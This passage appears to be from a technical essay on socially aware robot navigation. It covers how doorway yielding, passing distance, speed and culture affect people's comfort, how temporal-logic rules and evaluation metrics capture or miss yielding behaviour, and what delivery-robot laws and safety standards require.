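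The experiment suggests that two robots with identical doorway traces could leave very different impressions, because none of the six propositions records which way the robot faces. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to yielding, since the robot stepped aside in all four conditions. The aisle also had room for both the robot and the person, whereas at a doorway that only one of them can use at a time, the robot has to either wait or cut in.

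Some participants stepped to the same side as the robot and tried to make it change sides. It had no program for that, so it stood in front of them until they moved. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties of a socially aware robot: it protects people, minimises disturbance, shows where it intends to go, and resolves conflicts like these, if necessary at the expense of its own task. The survey notes that most research deals only with the first three.

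People in the golf-cart survey favoured signals for settling who goes first, but the survey's description had told them what the signal meant. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in which signals failed to prevent conflicts because participants didn't understand them. In a corridor 1.85 m wide, a robot with LED turn signals always moved to its left, starting 2.75 m from the participant, which was too late to avoid a conflict with anyone who had not reacted to the lights.

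Familiarity may solve part of this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which a robot had significantly fewer conflicts with people in a hallway after it demonstrated how it signalled. Hospital staff could learn a robot's signals this way, but most visitors would not have seen a demonstration.

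### How close is too close

The 0.8 m threshold has some empirical basis. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) asked 32 people to walk past Pepper, a humanoid robot, as it drove towards them at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance varied from 0.5 to 1.3 m. On a seven-point scale, average comfort rose from 4.1 at 0.5 m to 6.7 at 1.1 m. Beyond 0.9 m, comfort did not change significantly from one distance to the next.

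Neggers and colleagues describe the relationship with the curve

comfort = 1 + a(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)),

where d is the distance, a sets the highest comfort that the curve approaches, and σ sets how much distance people need before they feel comfortable. The curve has no sharp step. A rating of 6 corresponds to 80 cm, but Neggers and colleagues say that they chose 6 arbitrarily.

They also measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, so a distance of 80 cm leaves a gap of about 36 cm between the two surfaces. The crowd rewards used in training are often based on this surface gap. A designer who copies 80 cm into such a formula makes the robot stay 44 cm further away than the experiment suggests, and may cause it to freeze in places where people would have been comfortable.

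The order of the trials also affected the ratings. Average comfort was 5.6 when the robot passed closer each time and 6.2 when it passed further away each time, although the distances were the same. Neggers and colleagues suspect that people compared each pass with the one before. Comfort therefore depended on earlier passes as well as the current distance, so a threshold on current distance alone cannot fully capture it.

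### Speed and direction

In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues used an industrial robot at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s and analysed ratings from 21 people. Faster passes were generally less comfortable, and people needed more distance as speed rose. At larger distances, the slowest speed did not fit this pattern, possibly because participants had to stand and wait for the robot to finish.

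Participants rated overtaking lower than passing head-on, with averages of 4.6 and 5.5. Part of the difference is due to speed, because the robot overtook only at the two highest speeds, but overtaking also scored lower when the speeds matched. People can't easily see what a robot behind them is doing, so a robot may need to keep a larger distance when it follows someone through a doorway than when it meets them face to face.

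Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, tested faster robots in a hallway 3.2 m wide. A hidden operator drove the robot past 32 volunteers at either 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher one. Of six measurements, the shortest time to collision had the strongest statistical association with comfort. Time to collision is the time until the robot and the person would collide if both kept their current course and speed. Minimum distance and robot speed were nearly tied for second.

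Their data show that a distance threshold gives little information about an individual encounter. In the table, "comfortable" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Condition | Trials | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Distance always at least 1 m | 62 | 76% |
| Distance below 1 m at some point | 83 | 58% |
| Time to collision always at least 0.7 s | 42 | 76% |
| Time to collision below 0.7 s at some point | 103 | 61% |

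More than half of the people were comfortable when the robot broke the one-metre rule, and a quarter were uncomfortable when the robot followed it. A score that combined all six measurements separated the trials better, with 78% comfortable in one group and 49% in the other. It classified 96 of the 145 trials correctly, compared with 95 for always guessing "comfortable".

Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested these predictors on the same trials they had used to design them, so the figures may overstate how well the predictors work. Their volunteers also had an unusually positive attitude to robots, and 20 of the 32 were already familiar with mobile robots.

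### Size, culture and setting

People don't adjust their personal space in proportion to a robot's size. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), 40 participants approached a 58 cm robot placed at about eye level and stopped 48 cm away on average. Scaling the usual personal zone of 45 to 120 cm to the robot's height would give 16 to 42 cm. In studies reviewed in *SensHRPS* (2025), taller or more human-like robots often needed more space, and the robot's direction and social role also changed the preferred distance.

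Culture probably matters as well. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites an experiment in which Arab and German participants preferred different distances from a robot during a conversation. Preferred distances in conversation are a poor guide to those at a doorway, though, and recent research offers little better evidence. *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) reviewed 39 experiments on distances between people and robots published from 2020 to 2025. None included culture as a variable, and only one examined robot height. Thirty took place in laboratories and two outdoors.

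Nahum and colleagues also cite conflicting results about direction, with people needing more space in front of them in some experiments and more behind them in others. Using a larger threshold to allow for all this uncertainty has a drawback too. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) summarises a corridor experiment by Pacchierotti and colleagues in which very wide detours seemed inefficient to people.

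### When the distance rule punishes waiting

A fixed threshold can also conflict with yielding. In the 95 cm aisle, a person about 40 cm across can walk past the 54 cm robot if it keeps against one wall. If we treat both as circles, their surfaces are less than 0.8 m apart along about 2.4 m of the person's path relative to the robot.

The rule G F[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8) favours a robot that squeezes past a person over one that waits, because it allows the gap to stay below 0.8 m for less than two seconds. If the robot stands still and the person walks past at 1 m/s, the gap is below 0.8 m for 2.4 seconds and the robot breaks the rule. If the robot instead drives past the person at 0.5 m/s, the gap is below 0.8 m for only 1.6 seconds and the robot complies.

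Exempting a stationary robot would fix this case, but it would also let the robot stay next to somebody's desk all afternoon. A better exception would apply only while a person is passing, but it would need another proposition, whose label could also be wrong.

STL can express more realistic limits. The designer could make the required gap grow with the robot's speed, require a larger gap behind people than in front of them, or set a minimum time to collision. The designer still has to choose the numbers, and because they vary so much, the best source is probably a trial with the actual robot and the people who use the building.

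### Scoring a run

Francis and colleagues proposed common standards for evaluating social navigation, based on discussions among researchers from universities and companies. They name eight principles, some of which temporal rules can cover much better than others.

| Principle | What a temporal rule could cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | the robot never touches anyone |
| Comfort | distance, speed and the time spent close to a person |
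| Legibility | required signals, but not whether people understand them |
| Politeness | not cutting people off, saying "excuse me" before passing close |
| Social competency | conventions such as keeping right or taking turns |
| Understanding other agents | nothing directly, although labels such as "conflict" depend on it |
| Proactivity | a time limit after which the robot must offer a way out of a deadlock |
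| Contextual appropriateness | which rule takes priority in which situation |

Their example of why context matters is a hospital robot that brings an emergency drug to a doctor. Delivering the drug matters more than politeness in this case, so a rulebook that always ranks yielding above delivery would be wrong.

Francis and colleagues suggest metrics that are less detailed than the principles. These metrics include success, collisions, time to reach the goal, time spent almost stationary, minimum distance from a person, minimum time to collision, and the share of the run in which the robot stays out of people's personal space, for which 0.5 m is a common threshold. Francis and colleagues advise researchers to choose such thresholds to suit the setting and to report them.

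Like the measures reported for JESSI, none of these metrics records who went through a door first. Of the two doorway runs in the introduction, the one where the robot cuts in scores better on time to the goal and time spent stationary. Minimum time to collision might show that the robot drove at the opening. Aggregated time is the total time several cooperating agents take to reach their goals, so it would include the person's delay if the evaluators counted the person as one of those agents.

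The count of cut-ins per hundred encounters, suggested earlier for training experiments, would fill this gap. It would also suit another recommendation by Francis and colleagues, who point out that scores for single steps rarely add up to a good measure of the whole task. They say reinforcement learning may do better with a score for the complete run, even though the reward then arrives late.

Francis and colleagues regard people's ratings as the best measure of social behaviour, and use computed metrics mainly because surveys are slow and expensive. A count of how often a robot violates the formula for yielding would also need to be validated against such ratings. If people rated robots with few violations no better than robots with many, the formula would not capture what bothers them.

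### Robots in daily use

Robots in working buildings have already used temporal logic to plan tasks, though not to govern their social behaviour. *Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner in which the designer writes a task, such as visiting several rooms, in a part of LTL whose formulas a finite run can satisfy. The robot's map is an MDP whose probabilities and travel times come from earlier trips at the same time of day. Probabilistic model checking then finds the policy with the highest chance of completing the task. If the robot can't complete the whole task, the policy completes as much as possible, and it treats minimising time as a lower priority.

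The planner belongs to a line of work that included long trials outside the laboratory. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2017) report in *The STRANDS Project* that robots in security and care settings ran for a combined 104 days over four deployments and covered 116 km. No experiment with reward machines has spent nearly as much time among people. But the planner's guarantee concerns the task, and its map represents a person blocking a corridor only as a lower chance of getting through or a longer travel time. The policy may therefore choose another route without representing whose turn it was to pass.

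Experience with a robot can also make it look safer than it is. Francis and colleagues describe robots that had a good safety record around their developers but collided with visitors. An investigation concluded that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. Counting their collision-free encounters would therefore have overstated how safe the robots were around visitors. A rule against contact would have registered each collision, but only after it happened.

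In a well-known complaint from 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to leave the road before the traffic light changed. By her account, the robot was waiting to cross. Its behaviour would have satisfied a rule requiring it to stay out of the road until the way is clear.

Catching the problem takes a rule about where the robot waits, for example:

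G(approaching → F[0,2] ¬on_ramp).

Whenever somebody is approaching the ramp, the robot must be off it at some moment within two seconds. This alone would let the robot return at once, so the designer would also have to forbid it to re-enter until the person has passed. The rule works only if the robot can recognise a wheelchair user who is still in the road, and if it has somewhere to go. It would be simpler to forbid the robot to wait on ramps or directly in front of doorways at all.

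### What laws and standards require

Florida's statute on personal delivery devices, section 316.2071, gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but also requires it to yield the right of way to pedestrians and not to interfere unreasonably with them or with traffic. The duty not to interfere could apply to a robot that blocks a ramp, which the duty to yield might not cover.

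The statute leaves much more open than the give-way rules for ships. It doesn't specify how near a pedestrian must be before the duty begins, whether slowing down is enough, or when the robot may go again. It also sets no passing distance and no limit on how long a robot may block someone's way. A designer has to make these decisions to turn the statute into a formula, and a court might disagree with them, so proving that the robot satisfies the formula would not prove that it complies with the law.

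The first edition of ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots published in 2014, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce the risks and verify the protective measures. It doesn't require them to write rules in temporal logic or to verify a learned policy exhaustively.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses learning more directly. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether a policy that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory counts as self-evolving is open to interpretation, and a learned policy behind a conventional emergency stop might not count as a safety component. The regulation does not prescribe formal specification or any particular method of verification. It requires such machines, where relevant, to respond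 to people "adequately and appropriately", but manufacturers must work out what that means in specific situations, such as at a door.
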